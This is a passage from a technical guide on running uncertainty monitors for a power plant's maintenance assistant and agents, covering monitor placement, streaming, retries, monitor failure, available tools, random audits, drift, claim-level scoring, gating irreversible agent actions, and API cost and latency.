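Once the plant has a score and a threshold, it has to decide where in its software to run the monitor. That choice determines whether the score arrives before or after the technician reads the answer.

### Three placements

If the monitor sits in the request path, the software holds each answer until it has been scored. The technician who asks about the coupling bolts won't see the answer of 85 if its score is below the threshold. However, every answer arrives later, including the 95% that are correct, and a broken monitor can stop the whole assistant.

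The software can also show the 85 at once while the monitor scores it, then put a warning over it if the score is low. If the warning takes three seconds, the technician will have read the figure but probably won't have picked up a wrench. A warning that takes two minutes may appear when nobody is looking at the screen. The plant could reduce this risk by letting technicians read a figure immediately but keeping it out of the work order until the score arrives.

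In the third placement, the software scores stored questions and answers later, for example overnight. This adds no delay and leaves time for slow methods, but by then workers may have already used a wrong answer to tighten the bolts. It makes most sense as a first step. Before anyone depends on a threshold, the plant can use a month of scored logs, partly graded by engineers, to see which answers it would have held.

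### Streaming

Many assistants stream their answers, showing each word as the model writes it. A monitor in the request path needs the finished answer, so with streaming the technician reads "85" before the monitor can score the answer.

Cloud companies ran into the same conflict with their content filters. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for its filter, Bedrock Guardrails. In the default synchronous mode, the service collects a piece of the answer and scans it before passing it on. In asynchronous mode, it passes each piece on immediately and scans in the background. When it finds something forbidden, it blocks the pieces that follow, but the user has already seen the earlier ones, which may include the torque figure.

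You can adjust the size of the pieces. According to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026), the default is 50 characters, and larger pieces mean fewer checks but a choppier display. A 600-character answer needs twelve checks at the default size and three at 200 characters.

Microsoft's *Content streaming* recommends the default, filtered mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries and for any application that cannot remove text it has already displayed. The asynchronous mode is for products where speed is critical. Vercel's help page *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream* covers complaints that text from Microsoft's service arrived slowly and in big chunks. Users reported fixing this by switching to the asynchronous filter. A plant whose monitor holds text back until it has been checked should expect similar complaints from its technicians.

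Checking output in pieces works for a content filter because a threat is usually recognisable within a sentence. It is harder for an uncertainty monitor because whether a statement is correct can depend on what follows. For example, "Tighten to 85 newton metres" may be correct if the next sentence limits it to dry threads. Methods that compare repeated answers need complete answers, and trained scorers such as Pinocchio do worse with fragments.

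The plant should therefore turn streaming off for short answers such as torque values, which gain little from it. For long explanations, it could tell the model to put every figure in a separate field. It could then stream the explanation and hold back the figures until they have a score. The software would also have to check that the explanation contains no figures.

### What can follow a low score

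The cheapest response to a low score is to ask the model again and release the new answer if it passes. This can undo the work of the threshold. Suppose the assistant gets the coupling bolts right only one time in ten, and the monitor passes 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Each attempt then has a 26% chance of passing:

$$0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.26$$

After ten attempts there is a 95% chance that at least one answer has passed, and a passing answer is wrong 69% of the time (0.18/0.26). With a single attempt, the plant would have held this question about three times out of four. Scores for the same question tend to be similar, so real retries would probably pass less often than this, but they would still make a wrong answer more likely to pass. A second answer is more useful as a check on the first. If the two disagree, the plant should hold both.

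Searching for more sources can help when the assistant lacked the right manual page, because the second attempt has new information. If the question is vague, the software can ask the technician which pump they mean. Comet's *Prompt Uncertainty* describes a judge that checks for missing context or conflicting instructions before the question reaches the model. Depending on the result, the software can ask for clarification, pass the question to a person or use a more capable model.

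A stronger model is worth trying if it can correctly answer questions that the first one gets wrong. Hayes and colleagues had three models answer every question and picked the answer with the highest Pinocchio score. This gave 67.4% accuracy, a gain of 5.4% over always using the best single model. The plant would call the second model only after a low score, so it might not get the same gain. It would also need a separate threshold for the stronger model's answers, since a score of 0.95 may not mean the same thing for both models.

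Whatever remains goes to an engineer, or the assistant refuses to answer. A refusal takes no review time but leaves the technician to find the torque value alone, so it should at least link to the relevant manual page.

### Withholding errors and correcting them

Most of these responses can keep a wrong answer from the technician, but few of them produce the right one. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test*, published in November 2026, reports a benchmark of six layers of checks stacked on a system that extracts records. Voting among several answers and asking the model to correct itself only withheld doubtful records and did not recover accuracy. Deterministic checks (ordinary code that always gives the same result for the same input) beat paid models. The initial extraction limited how much the whole system could deliver because no later check could restore what it had missed.

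InfoQ recommends tracking yield as well as accuracy. At the plant, the monitor raises accuracy among released answers from 95% to 98.7%. But if yield means the share of all questions that end in a correct, released answer, it falls from 95% to 76%, because the monitor also holds 1,900 correct answers a day. A manager who looked only at accuracy would think the assistant had improved, when accuracy rose only because the monitor held some of its answers.

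The other recommendation is to replace generation with lookup wherever possible. At the plant, the model would only identify the pump and the bolt, and ordinary code would fetch the torque from a table. The model could then no longer invent a figure, though the answer could still be wrong if the model picked the wrong pump or the table was out of date.

*Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes how Microsoft engineers rebuilt a system for summarising industrial logs along these lines. Their prototype's outputs were all valid JSON, a standard data format, but none met the agreed structure. In the new version, the model only decides which section each log entry belongs in and fills the few fields that need judgement. Code then builds each record from the original log entry and adds the model's decisions, matching them by the entry's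 ID. All outputs then met the agreed structure, but the model's decisions could still be wrong, so a monitor could still be useful for them.

### When the monitor itself fails

The scorer may crash, or take so long that the software stops waiting. The plant then has to release answers without a score or hold them all for review. If the monitor is down for an hour and questions arrive evenly through the day, about 417 come in. Releasing everything lets through about 21 wrong answers, which cost $4,170 at $200 each. Holding everything requires 417 reviews, which also cost $4,170, so at these prices the plant can't choose between the two on cost alone.

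The plant should decide by type of question whether to hold answers for review. It should hold torque values and valve settings, and release part numbers with a notice that nobody has checked them. Releasing every answer could let through the few errors that cost far more than $200, because nobody knows which answers contain them. If the plant held every answer, technicians would wait or guess, because the engineers usually review about 96 answers an hour and could not suddenly handle more than four times as many.

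In *Multi-LLM validation*, Adlib, a company that sells document-processing software, gives similar advice for systems in which several models check each other. Adlib says that if one model fails to respond, continuing with the others suits lower-stakes work. It also advises the team accountable for the results to decide deliberately whether to continue, instead of accepting a system default.

A monitor's default for answers it can't score can be hard to notice. Arize, a company that makes tools for inspecting AI systems, publishes sample code for a monitor in *UQLM Confidence & Hallucination Risk*. If every scorer fails on an answer, the code records the risk as NaN ("not a number"). It then flags the answer as high-risk if the risk is at least 0.3. That comparison is always false for NaN, so an answer the monitor could not score goes unflagged, just as a safe one would. Hayes and colleagues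 instead gave unreadable replies from their judge a score of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.80, the plant would hold those answers.

Partial failures can also produce misleading scores. If two of five repeated requests time out and the remaining three answers agree, semantic entropy still indicates full confidence, although three matching answers are weaker evidence than five. The simplest way to find such problems is to switch off parts of the monitor during a quiet hour and watch what the software does.

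### What "plug-and-play" covers

UQLM is a free Python package from CVS Health. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *UQLM*, promise error detection "with minimal engineering effort". One command installs the package, and a few lines of code send a list of questions to a model, collect five answers to each and return scores between 0 and 1. According to the package's page, *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, scores based on repeated answers work with any model but add a medium to high delay and a high cost.

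Fitting UQLM into an existing assistant takes more work. It calls models through LangChain, a library that gives many companies' models a common interface, and normally sends the questions itself. The plant would have to replace its own API call, or keep the call and pass the finished answers to UQLM's separate scoring function. The "use_best" setting returns an answer from the most probable group of answers.

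UQLM's ready-made combination of scores averages exact matching, a test for contradictions and the model's judgement of its own answer. Exact matching fails when the model writes the same unit in different ways, so the plant should standardise units first or choose different scores. UQLM can also tune the weight of each score, but only if the user supplies questions with ideal answers. The answering model then grades its own answers against the ideal ones, unless the user also supplies a grading function. For torque values, a one-line function that compares the numbers would be safer.

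The user also has to choose the threshold. Arize's guide to using UQLM sets the risk limit at 0.3 in one step and 0.5 in later ones, without explaining either value. The guide also collects its five answers by asking for a list of five in a single request. The first answer is in the model's context when it writes the second, so it may repeat the first or avoid repeating it. Published results for five separate requests therefore don't apply to scores computed this way.

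Pinocchio needs even less code. After installing the package, a developer adds one line that loads the scorer and another that scores the API's response. The package downloads the small text-only version on first use, so the plant needs a machine that can run it and a network that permits the download. Hayes and colleagues prominently warn that Pinocchio may be miscalibrated on new kinds of data. They advise users to test it first on a labelled sample from their own application, which takes the plant weeks to grade. Recalibration is enough if the ranking is good but the probabilities are off, but they recommend further training if the ranking is poor as well.

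A method labeled "plug-and-play" can also require access to a model's internals. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) applies the label to a probe that reads a judge model's hidden states, so an API customer could use it only with an open judge model on its own hardware. The probe also gives conservative estimates and does worse on easier datasets, which is a drawback for an assistant that is right 95% of the time.

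Guardrail products are the easiest to switch on, but most of them check for something other than uncertainty. Microsoft's cloud filter runs prompts and answers through classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, each with four levels of severity. Kong's gateway sits between a company's software and its model providers and can pass text to AWS's filter. According to Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, it checks only the input by default, so a customer who wants answers checked has to change a setting. Bouchard and colleagues name NeMo Guardrails and LangKit as toolkits that do include uncertainty scores, but consider the range of scores narrow.

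With any of these tools, the plant must still supply a labelled set, a threshold, a fallback for failures and someone responsible for the result. InfoQ's *The Platform Engineering Playbook for Production LLMs* argues for a shared company platform that tracks prompt versions, enforces output formats and records the cost of each request. The central team running such a platform is well placed to run the monitor, but it won't know how serious an overtightened bolt is, so the maintenance department should be responsible for the threshold and provide the people who grade answers.

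### Results from production

Measured results from running systems are hard to find. A convincing case would report the error rate of released answers before and after a company added a monitor, and the share of answers the monitor held. Bouchard and colleagues don't give these figures for UQLM. Hyperscience, which sells document-processing software, reports that one of the largest US mortgage providers uses its mix of small and large models to verify income and assets. It also advises customers to route work by confidence, but gives no error rates for doing so.

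The "production use cases" that Hayes and colleagues describe for Pinocchio are simulations on benchmark questions, as they make clear for their medical example. That example uses 1,006 science and medical questions in place of patients' queries to a telehealth service. It assumes that a physician's review costs $25, a nurse's $10 and an automated reply $0.50. Routing by score cuts the total cost from $25,150 to $11,654, but 26 wrong answers are sent automatically.

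The total leaves out the cost of those 26 answers. The saving is $13,496, so it disappears if a wrong medical answer causes more than $519 of harm on average. The simulation also assumes that nurses and physicians correct every error they see. It is a useful template for a company's own calculation, but it doesn't show that the monitor would save money in a clinic.

### Why a monitor goes out of date

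A provider may replace the model behind the API. The new model makes different mistakes, so the same monitor score can mean something different. This is why Pinocchio needed recalibration on models it had never seen. A model change can also remove an output the monitor depends on. For example, a monitor that used log-probabilities from GPT-6 Sol would have stopped working on GPT-6.2.

The monitor's own software changes too. CVS Health's *Release Notes* (2026) list UQLM versions released on 10 April, 15 April and 1 May. One of them corrected how the package reads log-probabilities from Llama models, so an update could change the score for the same answer. The plant should pin the version it uses and test each update before installing it.

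The questions users ask also change. When the plant installs a new line of pumps, the assistant may find the old pump's manual and answer confidently from it, and every such answer could score above 0.95.

The engineers would not notice, because they see only the answers that the monitor holds. If the new pumps raised released errors from 100 a day to 300, the review queue would not change. The queue also makes the assistant look less accurate than it is, since 17% of held answers are wrong, compared with 5% of all answers. If the plant retrained its scorer only on reviewed answers, the training data would include none of the confident errors the scorer had missed.

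### Random audits

The remedy is to grade a random sample of released answers. At 50 a day, the plant would spend $500, about 1% of what it already pays each day for reviews and errors. That gives 350 graded answers a week, and at the usual released error rate of 1.3% about 4.5 of them will be wrong. Suppose the plant investigates whenever a week's audit finds nine or more errors:

| True released error rate | Chance of an alarm in one week | Chance within two weeks |
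|---|---|---|
| 1.3% (normal) | 4% | 8% |
| 2.6% | 56% | 80% |
| 3.9% | 93% | over 99% |

The rule would cause about two false alarms a year. It would probably detect a doubling of the error rate within two weeks, by which time the plant would have released about 1,400 more wrong answers than usual. A larger sample would detect the doubling sooner, and the plant could justify using one for the first weeks after any change.

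The engineers should grade these answers without seeing the scores, since they may only glance at an answer scored 0.98. LayerLens' *AI Quality Assurance for LLM Systems*, a vendor's article, also recommends reviewing high-confidence outputs and measuring how often graders agree with each other, because their standards can drift too. Two engineers could grade the same 20 answers each week to measure agreement, which would take little time.

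A random sample contains few of the dangerous answers. The plant releases about 4,900 torque values and 49,000 other answers a week, so a random 350 would include only about 32 torque values. The plant could instead audit 175 torque values and 175 other answers. Each audited torque value would represent 28 released ones, and each other audited answer would represent 280. If the engineers find 14 wrong torque values and one other error, the estimated total is 14 × 28 + 1 × 280 = 672 errors, or 1.2% of released answers. Dividing 15 errors by 350 would give 4.3%, which is far too high.

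An automatic judge can make the same audit more precise. Glide's *Uncertainty scores available* documents a method called active statistical inference, in which the judge labels every answer and people grade a few, mostly those on which the judge is least sure. The estimated error rate is

$$\hat{e} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ q_i + \frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i} (y_i - q_i) \right]$$

Here *q<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the judge considers answer *i* wrong and 0 otherwise, and *y<sub>i</sub>* is the engineer's verdict on the same scale. *π<sub>i</sub>* is the chance of answer *i* being picked for grading, and *ξ<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if it was picked and 0 otherwise. The judge's labels provide a first estimate, and the graded answers correct its bias. If the judge accepts an answer with a wrong torque and the engineer catches the error, an answer that had a 1 in 28 chance of being picked adds 28 errors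 to the estimated total.

Every released answer must have some chance of being picked for audit. If the plant audited only answers scoring below 0.97, it would learn nothing about the confident errors above that score. A very small chance is also a problem, because a single error could then add hundreds to the estimate.

### Tracking scores

Audits take days to reveal a change, but the scores are available immediately and cost nothing extra to record. If conditions stay the same, random variation will rarely move the daily number of held answers more than about 85 from the usual 2,300. Weekends and maintenance shutdowns will add to that variation, but a jump to 2,700 on an ordinary Tuesday is worth investigating. The cause might be a new model version, a damaged manual file or a batch of unusual questions.

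Steady scores are weaker evidence because confident errors about the new pumps would not lower them. Tracking the scores can therefore give the plant an early warning but can't replace the audit.

The plant should also rescore the same 200 stored answers every day. Since the answers never change, any change in their scores must come from the scorer. Some scorers return different scores for identical requests, as Hayes and colleagues found with Jev, the commercial decision model. The plant would need to record this normal variation first.

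### A fresh test before each model change

Before switching models, the plant should run the new model on its labelled questions. It can reuse the correct values, but it must grade the new answers because the old grades apply only to the old model's answers. Code can compare each new torque with the known value of 65, so engineers need to grade only the answers that require judgement. The plant can then recalibrate the scores, choose a new threshold and check it on answers that weren't used to choose it.

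Audited answers are a good source of new questions for this test because they come from current traffic. Held answers can go in too, but the plant must weight each answer according to its chance of being graded. Otherwise hard questions will count too much and make the new model look worse than it is.

Airbnb's *From weeks to a day* gives the example of two systems that score 0.812 and 0.819. Airbnb's evaluation team trusts such a small difference only if it survives a change of judge, metric version and sample. A result that passes a statistical test but reverses under another judge is not a reason to ship. For the plant, the important comparison is how many answers each model can release at the error rate the plant accepts. With 1,000 questions and an assistant that is wrong 5% of the time, that comparison rests on about 50 errors per model, so a gap of a few answers is not evidence that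 one model is better.

After the test, the new model can answer live questions for a week without technicians seeing its replies, while the old model stays in service. This catches problems that a stored test set would miss, such as timeouts or an unexpected answer format. If the provider withdraws the old model before the test is complete, the plant should hold all torque values and valve settings until it has a new threshold.

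## Scoring long answers and agent actions

A single score suits a torque value because the value is either right or wrong. Suppose instead that a maintenance manager asks the assistant for a two-page report on the feed pump, and the report makes 25 factual statements. If each statement independently has a 95% chance of being right, only 28% of such reports contain no errors. A monitor that held every report with a probable error would hold most of them, and the engineer could not tell from the score which statement to check.

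### Splitting a report into claims

The usual remedy is to score each statement separately:

1. The software sends the same prompt several times. It keeps the first report and uses the others for comparison.
2. A language model splits the first report into claims, each containing a single fact.
3. An NLI model estimates how likely each of the other reports is to entail each claim, and the software averages these probabilities.
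4. The software flags the claims with low scores, or removes them and has a model rewrite the report from the rest.

For a claim *s* and *m* other reports *y<sub>j</sub>*, the score is

$$\text{score}(s) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} p(y_j \text{ entails } s)$$

Suppose the report gives 85 newton metres for the coupling bolts. Of five other reports, two also give 85, one gives 65, and two don't mention the bolts. The entailment probabilities might be 0.95, 0.93, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.05, which average to a score of 0.40. SelfCheckGPT would penalize the claim less, because it counts only contradictions and only one report contradicts it.

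*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared several versions of this method. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, wrote 500 biographies and answered 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Each model also wrote ten more responses to every prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the responses into claims and graded each one against Wikipedia.

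The best claim-level score for each model and dataset had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.80, and the simple entailment score was always within about 0.01 of the best. The entailment score beat a score based on contradictions in all ten combinations of model and dataset. A claim's absence from the other responses therefore seems to be a warning sign even when none of them contradicts it. Using more than five other responses hardly helped.

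Scoring whole sentences is cheaper but less accurate than scoring individual claims. A sentence often contains several claims, and one wrong claim makes the sentence wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 72% of claims right in the biographies it wrote, but only 46% of sentences, and no sentence-level score had an AUROC above 0.72.

Removing the lower-scoring half of the claims raised the accuracy of those biographies from 72% to about 90%. For every 100 claims, this removed about 23 wrong ones but also 27 correct ones, and kept 45 correct ones and 5 wrong ones.

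Flagging doubtful claims is therefore safer for the plant than deleting them. Bouchard and colleagues also warn that the filtered text sounds more certain, which could lead readers to trust the errors that remain. Their software returns the rewritten version along with the original response and each claim's score. Most of the scores would also need recalibration.

Splitting a text into claims can change its meaning. For example, "Tighten to 85 newton metres if the threads are dry" might become two claims, and deleting the one about dry threads would leave an instruction that is wrong for oiled bolts.

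It also causes trouble for methods that turn each claim into a question and ask the model to answer it several times. Bouchard and colleagues give the example of the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor. "Comedian" is also a correct answer to "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", so disagreement doesn't mean the claim is false. These methods reached an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.65. *IUQ* (2026) proposes a related method that questions the model in a separate session, without the original text, and checks whether its answers contradict the claim.

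Scoring the claims in a report can't detect omissions. If the report leaves out a warning about residual pressure in the pump, there is no claim to score. Some methods collect claims from all the versions of the report, so they could recover the warning if another version includes it.

If the plant needs one score for the whole report, it can average the claim scores, which worked better in the test than taking the lowest one. But a high average can hide a low score for one dangerous figure among 24 harmless facts, so the plant should hold any report in which a torque value scores low.

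### How errors add up over many steps

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing an action, such as searching a database or sending an order, and reading the result before choosing the next one. At the plant, an agent might look up the coupling bolts, check the stock, order replacements and book a shutdown of the pump. If the task takes 20 steps and each has an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is

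$$0.98^{20} = 0.67$$

To raise this to 95%, the agent would have to get each step right 99.7% of the time.

Multiplying the agent's own confidence ratings can be far more misleading. If the agent rates each of 20 steps at 0.98 but has only a 90% chance of getting each one right, the product is 0.67, while the true chance of an error-free run is 12%. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in chains of only four questions. The expected calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for the products.

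Steps are rarely independent, because later ones use the results of earlier ones. Suppose the agent opens the right manual half the time, and both the part number and the quantity it orders depend on that. Each is right 50% of the time, and multiplying gives 25%, but both are right together 50% of the time. For two steps with success rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> and a correlation of *ρ*, the chance that both succeed is

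$$P(\text{both right}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1 \sigma_2$$

Here *σ*, the standard deviation of a step's outcome, is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*). In the example, both standard deviations are 0.5 and the correlation is 1, so the chance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50.

Lin and colleagues measured this effect in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent finds and moves objects. A planner in the simulation calculates how many steps remain, and they counted an action as wrong if it increased that number. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, multiplying the accuracies of each step gave a prediction that 49% of runs would have no errors in 20 steps. The actual share was 62%, because errors tended to occur in the same runs.

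Agents can also correct mistakes. In about 60% of the runs with an error, the agent later returned to where it had been before the first error. However, only 10% of the runs with an error succeeded, and only 8% did for a second model, Llama 3.1 8B. Lin and colleagues attribute the low success rates to the 50-step limit, because the agents used up too many steps correcting their errors.

The plant could score every step, the finished task, or only the actions that it can't undo.

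### Scoring every step

A monitor that scores each step could stop an agent before a small mistake spreads. But false alarms add up over a run. If the monitor flags 5% of correct steps, it will interrupt 64% of 20-step runs in which the agent makes no mistakes.

Defining a correct step is also hard. If the agent misreads the part number in step 3 and orders the wrong part in step 12, the order still follows from the information the agent has. A scorer could count step 12 as right because it achieved its immediate goal, or as wrong because the task can no longer succeed. The second definition is more useful, but nobody can observe during the run whether success is still possible.

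Hayes and colleagues used Pinocchio to predict whether individual steps in a model's reasoning were correct and got an AUROC of 0.53, close to chance. Pinocchio was trained on complete answers, so a scorer trained on labelled steps might do better.

The agent's own ratings were little help in ALFWorld. On average, both models rated the first wrong action at about 0.85, so a threshold of 0.80 would probably have let many of these errors through. Lin and colleagues also had the models estimate, at every step, the chance that the whole task would succeed. They compared these forecasts with a formula that used only the number of steps taken so far:

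| Score for predicting success | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's forecast for the task | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Product of its step ratings | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Number of steps taken | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The step count did well because successful runs tended to finish early. Llama tended to give higher forecasts in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. Qwen's forecasts were too low at the start of a run and too high near the end, by an average of 42 percentage points in the last ten steps.

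These are small models, and the result was different for Gemini 3.1 Pro answering questions by document search. Its runs averaged 2.7 steps, so the step count predicted almost nothing (AUROC 0.50). The model's forecasts ranked the runs better but were still overconfident at every step. The plant should check that any step-level score beats a simple step count on its own tasks before paying for it.

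Training a better scorer requires labels for individual steps. One way to produce them is to restart a task many times from each intermediate state and record how often the attempts succeed. As Lin and colleagues note, a system called Math-Shepherd does this for mathematical reasoning. The plant would need a simulator to do the same, because it can't return a real pump to an earlier state dozens of times.

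### Scoring the finished task

Scores for whole runs have done better. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested them on 478 tasks in which an agent uses software tools over several turns. Some of the tasks involve customer service for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. Five models each attempted every task once at temperature 0 and three more times at 0.7. Bouchard and Chauhan then used the scores to predict whether the first run succeeded.

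The simplest method compares the final messages of different runs, as if they were short answers. But an agent can end every run with "Your order has been placed" even if it ordered different parts. Action-set consistency compares the types of action in two runs, dividing the number of types they share by the number that occur in either. If one run looks up the part, checks the stock and places an order, and another only looks up the part and orders it, the score is 2/3. The measure ignores the details of each action, so orders for two different parts still count as a match.

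In another method, a judge model reads two complete runs and decides whether they led to the same outcome. The agent can also assess its own run from the transcript. The table shows the average AUROC of the best score of each type, chosen separately for each model and dataset:

| What the score uses | Extra runs | Average AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between actions | 3 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
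| Agent's assessment of its own run | 0 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Judge's comparison of outcomes | 3 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Token probabilities | 0 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Agreement between final messages | 3 | 0.60 | 0.83 |

Choosing the best score each time makes these averages somewhat optimistic. Self-assessment looks like the most practical choice, since it comes close to the best results with a single extra request. But it was unreliable on the airline tasks, where one version's AUROC ranged from 0.23 to 0.66 across models. There were only 50 airline tasks, so those figures are imprecise.

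Agreement between runs can mislead when an agent usually fails, because failed runs can have the same outcome and the score counts that as a sign of success. GPT-4o-mini completed only 11% of the telephone tasks, so the judge was mostly comparing one failure with another, and its AUROC was 0.34.

The performance of token-probability scores depended heavily on how the software combined them across steps. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telephone tasks, averaging one such score over all steps gave an AUROC of 0.73, while using only the first step gave 0.23. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares the average, the last step and the minimum. The minimum makes sense where one failed step ruins the task, but no rule worked everywhere in Bouchard and Chauhan's test.

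A trained scorer can learn how to combine the steps. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) computes 48 features of a run, including sudden changes in confidence between steps, and feeds them to a simple model. Lin and colleagues cite its results on eight benchmarks as evidence that such a score can be well calibrated and can distinguish successes from failures. The plant would need labelled runs to train the model and would have to replace any feature that relies on token probabilities.

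The software computes all these scores after the task is finished, when the agent has already ordered the bolts and booked the shutdown. Bouchard and Chauhan did not test whether acting on a score during a run would prevent harm, and they warn against relying on a score as a safety check without testing it on the intended task and model.

### Why repeating a run is difficult

The plant can ask about a torque value five times without changing anything else, but if an agent orders bolts five times, the plant gets five deliveries. Later runs also start from a different situation. The first order may use up the supplier's stock, so the second run has to find another supplier. That difference between the runs is not evidence of whether the first one was right.

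Two runs can also differ and both be correct. An agent might check the stock before looking up the price in one run and after it in another. A strict comparison would count this as a disagreement, but ignoring the order could hide a serious error, such as opening one valve before closing another.

Benchmarks avoid the side effects by running in a simulation, and the plant could do the same with a copy of its ordering system. The copy would have to respond like the real one, including delays and error messages. In conversational tasks, a person or a program must also play the user. Bouchard and Chauhan used a simulated customer, so some of the disagreement between their runs may have come from the customer's replies.

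A safer option is to pause before an action, ask the agent several times what it would do next, and compare the proposals without carrying them out. Bouchard and Chauhan tried this with GPT-4o-mini on the airline tasks and got an AUROC of at most 0.59. Agreement about the next action is of little use for detecting a mistake the agent made several steps earlier.

### Holding actions that cannot be undone

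A wrong search wastes a few seconds, but a wrong payment, database change or pump command can cause lasting damage. The plant can let the agent read manuals and prepare orders freely, and run the monitor only before actions that are hard to reverse. If 2 of the 20 steps are hard to reverse and the monitor flags 5% of correct actions, it will interrupt about 10% of error-free runs, compared with 64% if it checked every step.

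The chance of an error is not enough to decide which actions to check. Lin and colleagues use a measure called intervention advantage, which is the expected benefit of stepping in compared with letting the agent continue:

$$A = E[\text{value} \mid \text{intervene}] - E[\text{value} \mid \text{continue}]$$

Suppose an order has a 10% chance of being wrong and a mistake would cost $5,000. Continuing without review costs $500 on average, so a $10 review that catches the error saves $490 on average. A search with the same 10% chance of being wrong might waste only $2 of the agent's time. Continuing then costs $0.20 on average, so the same review would lose $9.80.

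For the $5,000 order, the cost formula gives a threshold of 0.998, which is stricter than any of the tested scores could support. Hayes and colleagues present Pinocchio as a gate for emails, trades and database changes, but their evidence is the routing simulation on benchmark questions, and they did not have an agent take any actions. At the 90% accuracy in that simulation, one in ten payments that went through would be wrong.

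A fixed limit on what the agent may do is more dependable. Lin and colleagues describe systems that allow or block whole classes of actions according to risk, without scoring each action. The plant could let the agent order parts worth up to $100, require approval above that, and give it no access to pump controls. It could also make some actions reversible, for example by holding payments for an hour or copying each database record before the agent changes it.

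When an action needs approval, the engineer has to see more than the action itself, because an order for 12 bolts looks reasonable even if the part number is valid but wrong. The software should show the manual page the agent took the number from, the pump it applies to and the result of the stock check. An automatic scorer needs the same history, but Pinocchio reads only 800 characters of an answer, which is too few to hold it.

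## What the monitor costs in money and delay

Every extra answer a monitor requests costs about as much as the one the technician sees. API providers charge by the token, with separate prices for input and output, and bill hidden reasoning at the output price.

### The bill for one question

If a monitor makes *n* extra requests per question, its added cost is

$$C = n\left[(t_{\text{in}} - t_{\text{cache}})\,p_{\text{in}} + t_{\text{cache}}\,p_{\text{cache}} + (t_{\text{visible}} + t_{\text{reasoning}})\,p_{\text{out}}\right] + S$$

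Each *t* is a number of tokens, and each *p* is a price per token. *t*<sub>cache</sub> is the number of input tokens that the provider has kept from an earlier request and charges for at a lower rate. *S* is the cost of computing the score, for example by running an NLI model or a trained scorer.

Suppose a typical question at the plant has 3,000 input tokens, mostly from manual pages, and the model writes 1,500 tokens of hidden reasoning and 200 visible ones. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, its top model until GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it on 17 November. One answer then costs $0.115, of which $0.030 is for input and $0.085 for output. Hidden reasoning accounts for $0.075 of the output cost, so a budget that counted only the visible text would be far too low. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in the family, costs a hundredth as much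 per token, so an answer using the same number of tokens would cost $0.00115.

Caching reduces the cost of five answers from $0.575 to $0.475, a saving of only about 17%. Repeated requests have identical input, which Astra reads from the cache for $1 per million tokens, but writing it to the cache costs $12.50 per million. Caching also doesn't reduce the cost of output, which makes up three quarters of the bill.

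The plant could also cache manual pages that many technicians ask about. In October, OpenAI added a 12-hour cache, which costs 2.5 times the input price to write. If reading from it costs a tenth of the input price, the cache pays for itself the third time someone uses the same pages.

A self-report is cheapest when the model gives it in the same request as the answer. Asking for a full distribution over candidate answers might add 100 input tokens and 60 output tokens, which cost $0.004 with Astra. The model may also reason longer as it considers the alternatives, and every 100 extra reasoning tokens add $0.005. If the software asks for the rating in a separate request, the model has to reread the manual pages and probably reason about them again, so the rating can cost nearly as much as another answer.

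A small trained scorer adds no API charges but needs a machine to run on. Hayes and colleagues report that the 8-billion-parameter version of Pinocchio takes about 0.1 seconds per answer on one GPU (the type of processor that runs most language models). The plant's 10,000 daily answers would keep the GPU busy for about 17 minutes. If the plant rents a GPU all day at an assumed $2 an hour, it pays $48, almost all of it for idle time.

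The table shows the daily bill for 10,000 questions, including the answers themselves:

| Monitor | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,150 | $11.50 |
| One self-report, same request | $1,190 | $11.90 |
| Small trained scorer, rented GPU | $1,198 | $59.50 |
| Five answers in all, with caching | $4,745 | $47.45 |
| Five answers in all, no caching | $5,750 | $57.50 |

With Luna, renting the GPU costs more than generating four extra answers per question. The plant may be able to avoid the rental cost by running the small released version of Pinocchio on a machine it already owns.

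The five-answer rows leave out the cost of comparing the answers. If the software compares every pair in both directions, five answers need 5 × 4 = 20 comparisons, ten need 90 and twenty need 380. A local NLI model does this cheaply. If the plant used Luna instead, with reasoning off and about 450 input tokens per comparison, 20 comparisons would cost about $0.001, nearly as much as one of Luna's answers. If the software compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group, it needs only 8 comparisons when all five answers agree.

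Customers who keep processing in a particular region pay 10% more than these prices for models released since 5 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models*.

### Delay

If the software sends all five requests at once, it has to wait for the slowest answer. Suppose nine in ten answers take 17 seconds and one in ten takes 40. A single request then takes 19 seconds on average. With five in parallel, the chance that at least one is slow is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%, and the average wait is 26 seconds. Sending the five requests one after another would take 97 seconds on average.

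The plant could send six requests and score the first five answers that arrive. This cuts the chance of a 40-second wait to 11% and adds $0.115 per question with Astra. However, the slowest answer may have taken longer because the model reasoned longer, so discarding it could remove the one answer that disagreed with the others.

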